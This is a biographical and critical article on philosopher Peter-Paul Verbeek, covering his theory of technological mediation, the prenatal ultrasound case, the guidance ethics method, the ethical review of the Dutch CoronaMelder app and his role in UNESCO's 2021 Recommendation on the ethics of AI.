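# Peter-Paul Verbeek: from philosopher of technology at Twente to rector in Amsterdam

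## Studies and professorship at Twente: how technology shapes action and judgement

Peter-Paul Verbeek (born 1970) is a Dutch philosopher of technology. Since 1 September 2026 he has been president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), a learned society that also advises the Dutch government. Before that he spent four years as rector magnificus of the University of Amsterdam, serving as its academic head and a member of its executive board. Verbeek became known at the University of Twente, a technical university in the east of the country, for his theory of technological mediation, which holds that technologies in use help shape how people perceive the world and act in it.

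He received his doctorate from Twente in 2000, became professor of philosophy of technology there and gave his inaugural lecture in October 2009. 4TU's *Peter-Paul Verbeek*, a profile by the federation of Dutch technical universities, gives the dates of his outside posts. He was guest professor at Aarhus in Denmark in 2006 and held the Socrates chair, a part-time chair in philosophy, at Delft from 2010 to 2012. He chaired the Young Academy, the KNAW's division for younger researchers, from 2011 to 2013, and was president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology, the field's international association, from 2013 to 2015. In 2018 he became a distinguished professor at Twente (*universiteitshoogleraar*, a title Dutch universities give to a few leading professors), and the KNAW elected him a member for life. He also chaired COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and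 technology. According to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW* (2026), he took office as rector on 1 October 2022 and chose to step down on 31 August 2026, the opening of the academic year.

### The Twente years

Verbeek studied philosophy of science, technology and society at Twente, and two older philosophers shaped his direction. Hans Achterhuis, who taught there, had argued in the 1990s that a society should build some of its moral demands into devices instead of addressing them all to people. For example, a turnstile that opens only for a ticket can replace a sign asking passengers to pay. The American philosopher Don Ihde had begun postphenomenology, which studies case by case how technologies shape people's relation to the world. Verbeek's dissertation combined the two interests. It came out in English in 2005 as *What Things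 Do*, which discusses earlier philosophers of technology critically and at length before turning to industrial design.

Three personal grants, a Veni, a Vidi and a Vici, then paid for much of the work. They came from NWO, the Dutch national research funder. *Innovation Impulses*, a report in Twente's university paper U-Today from when Verbeek won the first, explains that a Veni goes to a young PhD, a Vidi to an experienced postdoc and a Vici to a senior researcher who has already opened up a line of research. NWO covered 70 per cent of the money and the university the rest.

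With the Veni, Verbeek studied whether things have a morality and what that would mean for ethics. According to the project summary, the University of Twente's *Technology and the Matter of Morality (NWO-VENI)*, scholars had described at length how artefacts influence people but had mostly stopped there. Verbeek wanted to draw conclusions about right and wrong. With the Vidi, he studied brain implants, biotechnology and other means of altering human beings. He thought the debate about them was stuck between transhumanists, who welcome enhancement as the next step in evolution, and defenders of human dignity, who oppose all tampering with human nature. The University of Twente's *Technology and the Limits of Humanity (NWO-VIDI)* describes his plan to ask how people could deal with such technologies responsibly, and to consider everyday devices as well as spectacular ones.

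The Vici was for developing separate case studies into a general theory covering knowledge, ethics and metaphysics. The cases included brain imaging, sex selection and Google Glass, a computer display built into a pair of spectacles. The University of Twente's *Theorizing Technological Mediation (NWO-VICI)* shows that Verbeek also meant to correct a bias in his own school. Postphenomenologists had concentrated on what technologies do to people. To study how people take technologies up and make sense of them, he borrowed conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk.

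Biographies differ by a year on the dates of his first two awards, the Veni and the Vidi. 4TU gives 2004 and 2008, while his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, gives 2003 and 2007. The most likely explanation is that one counts from the start of the work and the other from the award of the grant, since Twente's project pages show the Veni running from August 2004 to March 2008 and the Vidi from September 2008 to April 2014. The biographies agree on 2014 for the Vici.

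### Technological mediation

A speed bump is one of the simplest examples of a technology that directly changes behaviour. Drivers slow down near a school, whether to protect children or their car's suspension, and the street is safer. Most of Verbeek's own examples are technologies that instead shape the experience on which people base a decision.

He set the thesis against two older views. Instrumentalists hold that technology is a neutral tool, good or bad only through the purposes of the people who use it. On their account a medical scanner supplies information, and morality begins afterwards, when doctor and patient decide what to do. The opposite view makes technology a power that takes hold of society and sets its course. Verbeek found versions of it in Martin Heidegger, who recommended an attitude of "releasement" towards technology, and in Jürgen Habermas, who feared that the "system"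 of administration and economy would invade the "lifeworld" of ordinary human dealings. (Whether either man was really a determinist is open to argument.)

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, credited Heidegger and Habermas with seeing how closely people and technologies are bound together, which instrumentalists miss. But he objected that they treated the bond as a threat, which made ethics a border guard keeping technology out of human affairs. He countered with an example from the Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries. Critics once condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, while today a surgeon who operated without it would be acting immorally. The early critics would have seen this change as a slide down a slippery slope. But moral standards changed along with the practice, and there was no fixed human morality outside the technology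 by which to judge it.

How a technology mediates depends on where it stands between a person and the world, and Ihde distinguished four positions. In an embodiment relation, people perceive through the technology and hardly notice it, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, they read it, as when someone interprets the number on a thermometer as cold. In an alterity relation, they deal with the technology itself as a sort of partner, as with a cash machine. In a background relation, the technology sets the conditions of experience without drawing attention, as central heating does.

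Verbeek added three more relations for technologies that don't fit these positions well. In a cyborg relation, the device merges with the body; the standard example is a brain implant. In an immersion relation, the surroundings sense people and respond to them, as in a smart home. An augmentation relation adds a second view of the world, as when someone wearing Google Glass sees the street through the lens while reading a display about it.

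So far this is a classification, and an instrumentalist could accept most of it. *What Things Do* contains a bolder claim. Classical phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty had hoped to describe the world as people experience it before any scientific analysis. Ihde gave up that hope because instruments are so often part of the experience. A radio telescope, for example, detects radiation that no eye can see, so the astronomer's image does not reproduce an earlier sight. Verbeek went further and argued that what the world is for people, and what people are in relation to it, takes shape in their encounter. On this view, subjects and objects do not exist ready-made before technology connects them. He writes that technologies help "constitute" both sides, and much of the later dispute is about how literally to take that word.

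### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek used pregnancy scans as his test case. In the Netherlands in 2008, couples could have two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth week, dated the pregnancy and was used to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold in the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. The second, at twenty weeks, checked the whole body for defects. Its timing mattered because more is visible by then and because Dutch law allowed abortion, under conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

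Verbeek begins with the image, which an ultrasound scanner makes from reflected sound. In Ihde's terms the relation is hermeneutic, because somebody has to interpret the image. At eleven weeks the fetus is, by Verbeek's figures, about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, yet on the screen it appears as large as a newborn. The image leaves out the mother's body, and the fetus seems to float in free space. When the scan reveals the sex, the parents can start using a name.

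As a result, the fetus becomes a person, separate from the woman carrying it, and many families put the print in the album as the baby's first picture. The fetus also becomes a patient, because software measures it and compares the measurements with norms to identify risks. Pregnancy turns into a medical process that needs monitoring.

The scan also changes the parents' roles. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the child to professionals, and people come to see her as the child's environment, possibly a harmful one, and may want to watch her habits. Fathers tend to feel more involved, and Verbeek adds that employers give time off for a scan more readily than for a visit to the midwife. Above all, both parents must now decide about the life of their unborn child. Verbeek describes this as a change from "expecting a child" to "choosing a child".

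The couple faces a series of decisions, starting with whether to have the scan. Once scans are routine, declining one is also a choice, which others may call irresponsible. If the estimated risk of Down's syndrome is high, the couple must decide about amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Only that test gave certainty, and it carried a risk of miscarriage of about 1 in 250. Verbeek points out that this was often greater than the risk of the syndrome. For a couple whose estimate was 1 in 1,000, the test was four times as likely to end the pregnancy as to find Down's syndrome, yet many couples had it despite the risk. If a test finds something, they must decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

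A scan may lead to an abortion by revealing a defect, or prevent one by strengthening the parents' attachment, and campaigners against abortion use the images for that purpose. Either way, the scan puts parents in the position of deciding. Verbeek remarks that even a couple who want only a due date will find it hard not to study the face of the person doing the scan.

The case is uneven as evidence. Verbeek did no interviews himself. He drew on other scholars' studies of prenatal care, and he relied on a report in the newspaper *Trouw* for the claim that the twenty-week scan had increased abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. The descriptive part of his argument does not depend on that claim, and that part has persuaded people who share few of his moral views. He returned to ultrasound in his 2011 book, and an essayist in *Public Discourse*, a conservative American journal, found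 many of his observations astute but judged that the analysis could fall short on moral grounds.

To explain what parents can do with such an analysis, Verbeek turned to the late work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had studied how the ancient Greeks and Romans handled sexual desire. They worked on their passions and gave them a style, rather than denying them or simply obeying a code, and so made themselves into people of a certain kind. Verbeek proposes the same attitude to technology. A couple can use the scan only for the due date. They can accept a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems, but refuse amniocentesis. They can have every test, or none. In each case they decide what sort of parents the technology will make them, instead of leaving that to the clinic's routine. On this account, people cannot escape the things that shape them, and freedom is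 a way of relating to those things. The idea is attractive, but it is demanding for a couple in a waiting room, and by Verbeek's own account the clinic had made the default hard to refuse.

### Moralizing Technology and the agency of things

*What Things Do* drew criticism before Verbeek published a second book in English. In the journal *Human Studies*, the American philosopher David Kaplan praised it for explaining how technology "co-shapes" experience and for its ideas about design. But he also listed three things it did badly, the first of which, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, was analysing the material conditions behind things. For example, a philosopher can describe in detail how a telephone changes a conversation without discussing the factory that made it. Verbeek answered his critics in the same issue, in 2009, under the title *Let's Make Things Better: A Reply to My Readers*.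 He returned to the political side of the complaint in later work. His University of Amsterdam profile, *Prof. dr. ir. P.P.C.C. (Peter-Paul) Verbeek*, lists a 2013 article on democratising technology and a 2020 chapter called *Politicizing Postphenomenology*.

*Moralizing Technology* (2011) gathered the work on ethics into one argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Technologies in use shape what people perceive and what they do.
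2. People make moral decisions on the basis of what they perceive, and carry them out in what they do. So technologies help to answer the question of how to act. This is moral mediation: the part technologies play in shaping moral perceptions, decisions and values.
3. Neither designers nor users fully intend that influence. The engineers who developed ultrasound did not set out to change what it means to expect a child.
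4. Moral agency therefore belongs to people and technologies together, and an autonomous human being is not its only source.
5. Designers settle much of how a technology will mediate, whether they mean to or not. They are doing ethics in material form, and ought to do it deliberately.

The second step is easier to accept if morality is understood broadly. In *Material morality*, her review of the book, van der Burg (2012) observes that morality appears in people's judgements, in their praise and blame, but can also remain implicit in what they think they have to do. If morality consists partly of unspoken expectations, a routine scan can change it without anyone making an argument.

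Many readers reject step four. They object that an agent forms intentions, can act for reasons and can take the blame. A scanner does none of this, so it cannot be a moral agent, nor part of one. Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn made this argument in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2011), which directly attacks Verbeek's statement that agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". They concluded that artefacts are neutral tools with, at most, instrumental value. Aaron Smith had raised a related worry about responsibility in 2003. He wrote that in complicated situations the human "prime mover" may be hard to find but is always there, and that if philosophers stop looking for that person, nobody will answer for what happens.

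Verbeek denies that intentions belong to people alone, though he does not claim that scanners have minds. A couple who decide to end a pregnancy after a twenty-week scan form that intention in response to the scan, which presents the fetus as a patient with a defect. Without the scanner, they would not have that intention. Verbeek therefore argues that it belongs to the people and the technology together, and that attributing it to the people alone leaves out the technology's part in forming it.

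This shows that the intention depends on the scanner, but it is less clear that the scanner shares in the intention. A letter from a hospital can also lead to a decision that nobody would otherwise have made, and few people would call the letter part of the agent. Verbeek's answer relies on the bold claim in *What Things Do* that people and things make each other what they are. If so, there is no subject, already formed apart from the scanner, to whom the whole intention could belong. A reader who accepts this will find shared agency natural. Someone who sees mediation as only a strong form of influence will side with Peterson and Spahn about agency, but will still have good reason to reject their conclusion that artefacts are neutral, since the ultrasound case counts against neutrality on either reading.

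The debate continued in a 2012 symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, with contributions from Peterson, Ihde and Verbeek, and in Verbeek's 2014 chapter *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*.

The quarrel matters much less in practice than its length suggests, because the fifth step, about designers, does not depend on the fourth. If a product will predictably change what its users notice and feel obliged to do, its makers bear some responsibility for that, whether or not the product counts as part of an agent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), an introduction to Verbeek's theory, puts the point modestly, saying that technology has moral significance and that everyone involved in its design and use has some influence over what that significance is. Verbeek likewise addresses his own advice to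 people, namely parents and designers.

The third step creates more problems for designers. If a technology influences people in ways no one intended, a conscientious engineer cannot simply choose a good moral effect and build it in. She can try to anticipate how people will use the technology, but some important effects will appear only once they use it.

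## Guidance ethics: DesignLab and advice to the Dutch government

Verbeek argued that designers do ethics in material form, which leaves unclear what work remains for ethicists. He answered this question in his inaugural lecture at Twente on 15 October 2009, where he repeated his complaint that ethicists act as border guards. *The limits of humanity*, the University of Twente's summary of the lecture, quotes him as saying that an ethicist who merely sets limits "pulls on an emergency brake that is not connected to anything".

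Verbeek argued that people have been technological beings from the start, so there is no purely human domain for ethicists to defend. He thought newer technologies blurred the boundary between people and technology further because they work inside the body. His colleagues at Twente, for example, were growing human tissue from stem cells and developing chips that a patient could swallow to detect cancer. He also argued that ethicists who only judge from a distance take no part in the debate in which engineers make their choices. He concluded that ethicists should join in developing a technology and in finding a place for it in society.

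His main example was deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deep in the brain reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Many patients' personalities also change, and Verbeek described the patient as a different person when the machine is on. He asked how such a patient can still be "themselves", how to weigh relief from symptoms against a change of character, and how doctors can use the technique responsibly. An ethicist acting as a border guard would instead ask whether doctors may use it at all.

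The premise that ethics has little influence is too strong. Dutch medical ethics committees can refuse permission for research on patients, so ethics often does have influence in hospitals. Verbeek's complaint fits software and consumer products better, since their makers seldom need an ethicist's permission.

### From lecture to workshop

Verbeek could try out this way of working at DesignLab, which he helped to found and later co-directed. The University of Twente's *Peter-Paul Verbeek member of the Royal Netherlands Academy (KNAW)* describes DesignLab as a platform where students, researchers, companies and public bodies work together on social problems. He ran a PhilosophyLab there to make philosophy part of design.

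The step-by-step method came from his work with ECP, a Dutch platform on the information society that brings together government, business, researchers and civil society. Verbeek and Daniël Tijink of ECP led a working group whose members came from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, several ministries, the national police, an energy company and care institutions, along with academics from other universities. In 2019 the two men published the result as a booklet.

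In *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* ("The guidance ethics approach"), Verbeek and Tijink (2019) replaced the question "yes or no?" about a technology with "how?". Guidance ethics guides a technology's design and use together with the people involved, instead of only judging whether society may allow it. ECP's *Guidance ethics approach*, an English introduction, derives this approach from technological mediation. The booklet illustrates the method's three phases with a case of artificial intelligence in psychiatric care.

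In the first phase, participants learn about the case, which is one technology in one setting. The description should be clear to an interested outsider and neither too broad nor too narrow. For a robot that helps disabled people eat, "robotics" would be too broad, and a single model with its serial number too narrow.

The psychiatric case concerned a system at the university hospital in Utrecht that estimates the risk of a patient becoming aggressive, for example within thirty days. It applies machine learning to anonymised clinical texts, such as intake and incident reports. The institution recorded hundreds of aggressive incidents a year. In tests, the system predicted them slightly better than the questionnaires staff used for this, and much better than the staff's own judgement. A second large institution had similar results. The hospital was not yet using the system. With a good estimate,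 staff and patient could choose a measure together, such as medication, more exercise or having a relative stay the night.

In the second phase, the dialogue, participants list the people the technology affects, including those who never use it, such as pedestrians in the case of cars. They then collect possible effects, good and bad, without yet asking how likely or desirable each one is. Finally, they look for the values behind those effects.

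In the psychiatric case, patients, relatives and care staff would all take part in the discussion. Better predictions might prevent violence, but psychiatrists might come to trust the system blindly, and it was hard to see how it reached its predictions. Verbeek and Tijink suggest that if someone feels controlled by the system, the underlying value may be autonomy or privacy. The booklet contains only fragments of this conversation, so it does not show how patients and staff weighed those values against safety.

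In the third phase, participants propose actions. They can change the technology, the setting or the way people use it, and the psychiatric case produced options of each kind:

- The designers could hide the system's estimate until the psychiatrist has entered her own, and could make its reasoning easier to follow.
- The hospital could set up a "red button" with which a patient or relative can have the estimate set aside, after which staff return to the old way of working. It could also agree with patients, families and staff when to use the system.
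- Staff could learn to explain the system as they would explain an MRI scan, and patients could learn that staff are using it and that they may ask for a second opinion.

Hiding the estimate at first applies mediation theory directly. A psychiatrist who has already seen a high number will probably read the patient differently, so the designers let her form a view before showing her the number. One of the published options would let people opt out, but none involves abandoning the system.

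### Review committees and lists of principles

Verbeek and Tijink object to what they call the standard model of ethical review, in which experts apply a moral theory to decide whether a technology is acceptable. They argue that moral standards change along with technology, a point Verbeek had already made about anaesthesia, and give privacy as a newer example.

Verbeek and Tijink also distinguish their method from the many ethical codes for AI. An expert group of the European Commission, for example, had drawn up ten requirements, including safety, transparency and respect for privacy. Such a list applies everywhere, but it does not settle what a psychiatric ward should do when openness about a prediction might upset a patient. Verbeek and Tijink use the codes for ideas about which values may be at stake. The later handbook for care workers advises introducing an existing list only after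 participants have named their own values, so that it does not steer them.

Dutch hospitals also had "moral deliberation", a structured conversation in which staff weigh arguments about a dilemma and form a judgement. A guidance session is just as respectful in tone, but it concerns a particular technology and should end in actions.

### Use in care and policy

The health ministry asked ECP to test the approach on AI in care. In 2020 ECP ran pilots at Leiden's university hospital, at the Trimbos Institute for mental health and at Siza, which cares for people with disabilities. It then turned the lessons into a handbook, Tijink's *Handleiding voor AI in de zorg* ("Manual for AI in care"), which sets out a four-hour workshop with about six weeks of preparation. Participants write down effects in silence for five minutes, so that everyone contributes, and later choose the three values that matter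 most. Small groups then look for actions that serve those values. A senior manager opens and closes the session, and the organisation's leadership later decides which actions to carry out.

Tijink reports that the method worked excellently in all three pilots and that all the participants were positive. But he helped to develop the method, and participants' approval is weak evidence that care improved. A better test would be to check a year later which actions the institutions had carried out and whether patients had noticed. No independent evaluation of that kind seems to have appeared.

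The approach spread. For their 2023 book, *De techniek staat voor iets* (roughly, "Technology stands for something"), Tijink and Verbeek drew on nearly a hundred sessions. They also considered how guidance could support supervision and legislation, using the European Union's AI Act as an example.

Verbeek also advised on technology in other posts. He sat on the board of the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of science and technology and informs parliament about them. He was a member of what Twente calls the advisory board of TNO, the national organisation for applied research. He also advised the responsible innovation programme of the research funder NWO, which paid for research into the ethical and social aspects of new technologies. He chaired an ethics committee in Enschede, Twente's home city.

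### The coronavirus app

In April 2020 the Dutch government was looking for a phone app to help trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19. In a proposal to the health ministry, *Voorstel gebruik Aanpak begeleidingsethiek bij introductie van corona-apps*, the platform ECP offered to organise "ethics tables" at which patients, care workers and politicians would join the experts. It also considered two possible app designs. One protected users' identities and left them to decide what to do after a warning. The other stored personal details centrally so that the authorities could reach people, and among the questions ECP listed for this design was whether to make the app compulsory. For both designs, ECP warned of a false sense of security, since people who received no alert might assume they were healthy.

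The ministry's first attempt failed. Seven developers presented apps at a public event on 18 and 19 April, experts criticised them heavily, and none met the requirements. Health minister Hugo de Jonge then had a team build CoronaMelder ("corona notifier"). Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. If a user tested positive and agreed to share their codes, the app warned other users who had been within about a metre and a half of them for roughly fifteen minutes. It did not record where they had met.

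The ministry hired the University of Twente to test the app with users, and an ethical assessment led by Verbeek became part of the work. He chaired a panel of six professors, four of them from Twente. They first met on 26 June and reported on 14 July. The panel had ties to the project. Verbeek sat on a task force that advised the ministry on behaviour, and another member, Lisette van Gemert, sat on two such task forces and led Twente's user test.

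Verbeek, Brey and colleagues (2020), in *Ethische analyse van de COVID-19 notificatie-app* ("Ethical analysis of the COVID-19 notification app"), judged the app by ten values, from voluntary use and privacy to effectiveness and proportionality. They approved of much of the design, in which the codes changed regularly, phones compared them locally, and the data disappeared after fourteen days. Users could delete a warning, so an employer could not demand to see it. They accepted that the government might make a moral appeal to citizens to install the app, as long as installing it remained voluntary.

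They were more critical of the process. The government had not set out its own standards for judging the app, so the panel had to write some. Nobody was carrying out a broad study of the app's effects on society, and the panel doubted that the schedule left enough time to act on criticism. It also set conditions for a general release:

- The technical tests and the privacy assessment had to turn out well.
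- Testing, contact tracing, public information, a complaints procedure and supporting legislation had to be ready.
- The law had to limit the app to warning people about COVID-19.
- Regular use should in principle end once an effective vaccine or medicine was widely available, or earlier on a fixed date, unless the authorities expressly decided to continue.

De Jonge replied two days later in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van VWS's *Infectieziektenbestrijding* (2020). He promised to take the panel's recommendations into account in building, introducing and explaining the app. He also announced a bill that would forbid anyone to require its use, so a restaurant, for example, could not turn away guests who did not have it. The panel cannot take sole credit for that clause, because parliament, the data protection authority and the national human rights institute had all raised the same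 worry. The panel wanted the legislation in place before the launch, but De Jonge considered this unnecessary and planned to start on 1 September, provided the remaining checks went well.

A citizens' panel met at DesignLab on 14 August to go through the guidance method, although De Jonge's July letter had already described the session in the past tense. According to the University of Twente's *Ethical test*, the organisers invited restaurant owners, physiotherapists, police officers, medical staff and people with no special role. Verbeek explained that many of the ethical questions concerned the app's use and its place in society, not only its technical design. The university reported that one participant thought the needs of society should come before those of the individual. The citizens were to send their recommendations to the ministry about two weeks later. By then they could influence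 the rules and publicity more easily than the design, since the app was due in the app stores on 17 August.

The national launch was delayed until October 2020, after parliament had passed the law, which met the panel's condition. Wesselink (2020), in *More than half of the Dutch population expressed privacy concerns*, reported 3.6 million downloads by early November, about a fifth of the population. In a Twente survey that summer, 68 per cent of respondents were moderately to very concerned about privacy, and many feared the false sense of security that ECP had described in April. The ministry switched the app off in 2022, long after it had offered every adult a vaccine.

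### Whether the panel could have said no

Verbeek and Tijink start by asking how to introduce a technology because an early vote for or against it cuts off the search for improvements. Critics can object that someone who asks only "how" has already accepted the technology. Verbeek and Tijink answered in the 2019 booklet that "not" remains a possible answer to "how", and that it is better not to use a technology that proves incompatible with people's values.

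The coronavirus panel's conditions amounted to a provisional refusal, since the app was not to go ahead if the tests failed, but the panel did not say what would count as failure. In a field test in June, the app gave a warning in 73 per cent of the situations that called for one and a false alarm in 27 per cent of those that did not. The panel considered false alarms worse than missed warnings, because they could send healthy people into quarantine, yet it named no acceptable rate of false alarms. The ministry's advisers found the technique reliable enough.

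The panel also ruled out by assumption the two most natural grounds for rejecting the app. Verbeek and colleagues wrote that they assumed its introduction was at least desirable, and perhaps necessary, and that no less burdensome alternative existed. They gave the first assumption some support by citing the state's constitutional duty to promote public health and the government's plan for a law, but a duty to fight an epidemic does not show that this app would help.

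The Rathenau Instituut, on whose board Verbeek had sat, argued in *Considerations arising from the letter to parliament on the introduction of ‘CoronaMelder’* (2020) that the app's infringement of citizens' rights was justified only if it was demonstrably necessary. It put adequate capacity for testing and contact tracing first. Experts at a hearing gave similar advice, according to notes by the Ministerie van VWS. They recommended starting again and settling the goal before choosing the means.

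Verbeek gave a more general reply in an interview about life after the pandemic. According to the editors' summary in *Naar een morele agenda na de coronacrisis* (2020), an issue of the Dutch bioethics journal Podium voor Bio-ethiek, he argued that there is no point in simply rejecting technologies such as a tracing app, because technology is part of what makes people human. This is a good argument against rejecting technology as such, but it gives no reason to accept any particular app. Verbeek and Tijink's book has examples of people refusing particular technologies, including Second Life, an online world that most people ignored.

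The booklet's answer is better, but the workshop makes it hard for participants to reject a technology. The organisation considering the technology usually calls the session. In Tijink's handbook, the moderator stresses at the start that the aim is not to judge, partly to be able to return to this if the conversation drifts. When the expert explains what problem the technology should solve, it would be natural to ask whether anyone needs it, but at that stage participants may ask only for clarification.

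## UNESCO and the ethics of artificial intelligence

Verbeek and Tijink used lists of ethical principles for AI only as a source of ideas. In the same years, Verbeek helped UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, write a global list of such principles. He did this first through UNESCO's advisory commission COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology.

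UNESCO decided to establish COMEST in 1997. According to *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* (2021), an article in the magazine of the international chemistry union IUPAC, the commission advises UNESCO on its work in the ethics of science and serves as a forum for exchanging ideas. It has eighteen appointed members from different professions and parts of the world, and another ten who represent major scientific organisations. COMEST cannot make rules itself, and only the member states, meeting in UNESCO's General Conference, can turn its advice into an official text.

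UNESCO's Director-General, Irina Bokova, appointed Verbeek to COMEST in 2016 for four years. He told the University of Twente at the time that technology raises new ethical questions but also "will influence our ethical framework as a whole". In July 2019 the university announced that he would chair COMEST for two years. The Dutch UNESCO commission instead lists him as a member from 2016 to 2019 and as chair from 2020 to 2023. The later end date is probably right, because an author page by his publisher, Boom, describes him as both rector in Amsterdam and chair of COMEST, and he became rector only in October 2022. A second two-year term as chair would explain the later date.

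### The 2019 study

In August 2018 UNESCO asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. Verbeek coordinated the working group with Marie-Hélène Parizeau, a philosopher at Laval University in Quebec, and the group finished in February 2019. It advised UNESCO to prepare a "standard-setting instrument", an official text on which states agree. A UNESCO press release, reprinted by UP' Magazine as *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), announced that the study would go to UNESCO's Executive Board in April.

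Verbeek presented the study at a United Nations forum in Geneva while the board was discussing it in Paris. The live captions, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), are rough but clear enough to follow his argument. He called AI "a technology of the mind" because it affects how people think, understand the world and make choices. UNESCO's fields are education, science, culture and communication, all of which depend on how people think. AI therefore concerns UNESCO more directly than most technologies do. He compared it with writing, which changed how memory works, and with the printing press, without which he thought the scientific revolution could not have happened.

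This argument restates technological mediation for diplomats. It was also useful to UNESCO, which needed a reason to write its own principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was about to adopt a set in May, and Amandeep Singh Gill, another speaker in Geneva, had already counted more than a hundred initiatives.

The study went through UNESCO's fields one at a time. In education, it called for teaching people to understand AI and think critically about its output, and for teaching engineers ethics. It said scientists had to consider what counts as an explanation, or as expertise, when an algorithm produces the result. In culture, Verbeek asked what machine translation would do to small languages. On journalism, the study raised questions about disinformation and freedom of expression. COMEST also covered Africa, gender, the environment and peace, where it wrote that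 AI should never operate outside human control.

Its description of the technology is now out of date. COMEST defined AI as machines that imitate certain functions of human intelligence, such as perception, reasoning and language, "and even producing creative work". Verbeek's examples in Geneva were systems that support one kind of decision, such as a diagnosis, a verdict or a choice between job applicants. General-purpose chatbots reached a mass public only at the end of 2022. Their successors write essays and software on request, and as "agents" they carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the assumption that a person stands ready to judge each result has not held up well. The concern about critical thinking remains relevant, since far more people now get explanations from a machine.

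### From twelve principles to ten

In November 2019 the General Conference decided that UNESCO should prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all the world's regions in March 2020, and Verbeek became one of the group's vice-chairs. The group worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version within about six weeks.

The experts started from a working document, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which summarised the twelve general principles in the COMEST study. After a public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments, they completed UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which contained four values and ten principles. The table shows what happened to COMEST's twelve principles.

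| Principle in the 2019 study | What it required | Place in the September 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI follows international human rights standards | Part of the first value |
| Inclusiveness | AI avoids bias, allows for diversity and creates no new digital divide | A value, and also the principle of fairness |
| Flourishing | AI improves the quality of life | A sentence under the first value |
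| Autonomy | Humans stay in control at all times | "Human oversight and determination" |
| Explainability | AI gives insight into how it works | Joined with transparency |
| Transparency | The training data are open to view | Joined with explainability |
| Awareness and literacy | Citizens have a basic understanding of AI | Kept |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies take ethics into account | Joined with accountability |
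| Accountability | Someone can be held to account for AI-driven decisions | Joined with responsibility |
| Democracy | AI is in line with democratic principles | No principle of its own |
| Good governance | Governments report on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security | A broad principle on governance, without that duty to report |
| Sustainability | Benefits outweigh the environmental cost of the whole production cycle | A value and a principle |

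The experts also added principles that the study's list lacked, including privacy, safety, security and proportionality. Proportionality means that an AI method should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires. Oddly, the commission on the ethics of technology had given neither privacy nor safety its own principle, though most other lists did.

The principle of autonomy changed most. COMEST had required human control "at all times". The working document already included a note that human control could sometimes be harmful and that constant control might not always be possible. A car's emergency brake, for example, is useful because it works without the driver having to act first. The September draft allowed people to leave decisions to AI systems in limited contexts, but people were to decide when to do so and remained responsible for the outcome. The draft also required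 that a human make the final decision in matters of life and death. The adopted text adds that, as a rule, people should not cede such decisions to AI systems.

The new version is more realistic but weaker. "At all times" would forbid much useful automation, but an inspector could check compliance. Under the later wording, a hospital or an army can hand over control and still comply, as long as someone chose to do so and can be identified afterwards.

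### The negotiations

Governments had until the end of 2020 to comment on the draft, and 48 member states did so. Government representatives then met online in April and June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the April session covered only a small part of the text, so the chair arranged twelve extra days of talks, in which delegates dealt with more than 300 amendments.

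Some of the disputes were philosophical. In April, delegates could not agree whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological", because they disagreed about whether the term "AI systems" covers only the machinery or also the people and institutions around it. They ended the dispute in June by deleting the adjective. Verbeek's whole theory bears on the question of what an AI system includes.

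Governments argued longer about ethics and law. Some feared that ethical principles might replace human rights. The chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended this, but they still insisted that human rights law come first, with ethics as guidance for a technology that changes quickly. They also removed some of the rights the experts had included. The September draft gave people a "right" to know when an algorithm was behind a decision. Several delegations wanted to recognize only the rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948, so the final text could not call this a right, though it kept privacy as one.

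The majority held firm on other points, keeping a provision that states should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property or be sued. Japan commented that the question might become relevant later and should be left open. The majority also kept a sentence under which transparency may require sharing code or data where someone foresees serious threats to human rights. Singapore objected that the sentence did not specify who should receive the code or data.

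UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation names the COMEST study as the source for its treatment of education, science, culture and communication.

### Verbeek's share in the text

Verbeek had leading roles in the study and in the drafting group, but neither text shows who wrote which sentence, and the rapporteur's report does not mention him. It is therefore wrong to call the Recommendation his, and one can only compare it with what he wrote elsewhere.

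In May 2020 the experts published UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which included the clearest echo of Verbeek's ideas, a paragraph on how interactions between people and AI affect "our understanding of both human beings and technologies". This is close to the claim in *What Things Do* that people and things shape each other. By September the draft no longer had that paragraph and only mentioned "human self-understanding" in a list of long-term concerns.

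A second passage is closer to guidance ethics. In the adopted text, ethics is a basis for the "evaluation and guidance" of AI technologies, and when principles conflict, people should assess the situation together with those involved. But the text also offers societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". The Recommendation is better for including both Verbeek and Tijink's question and the yes-or-no question they wanted to replace.

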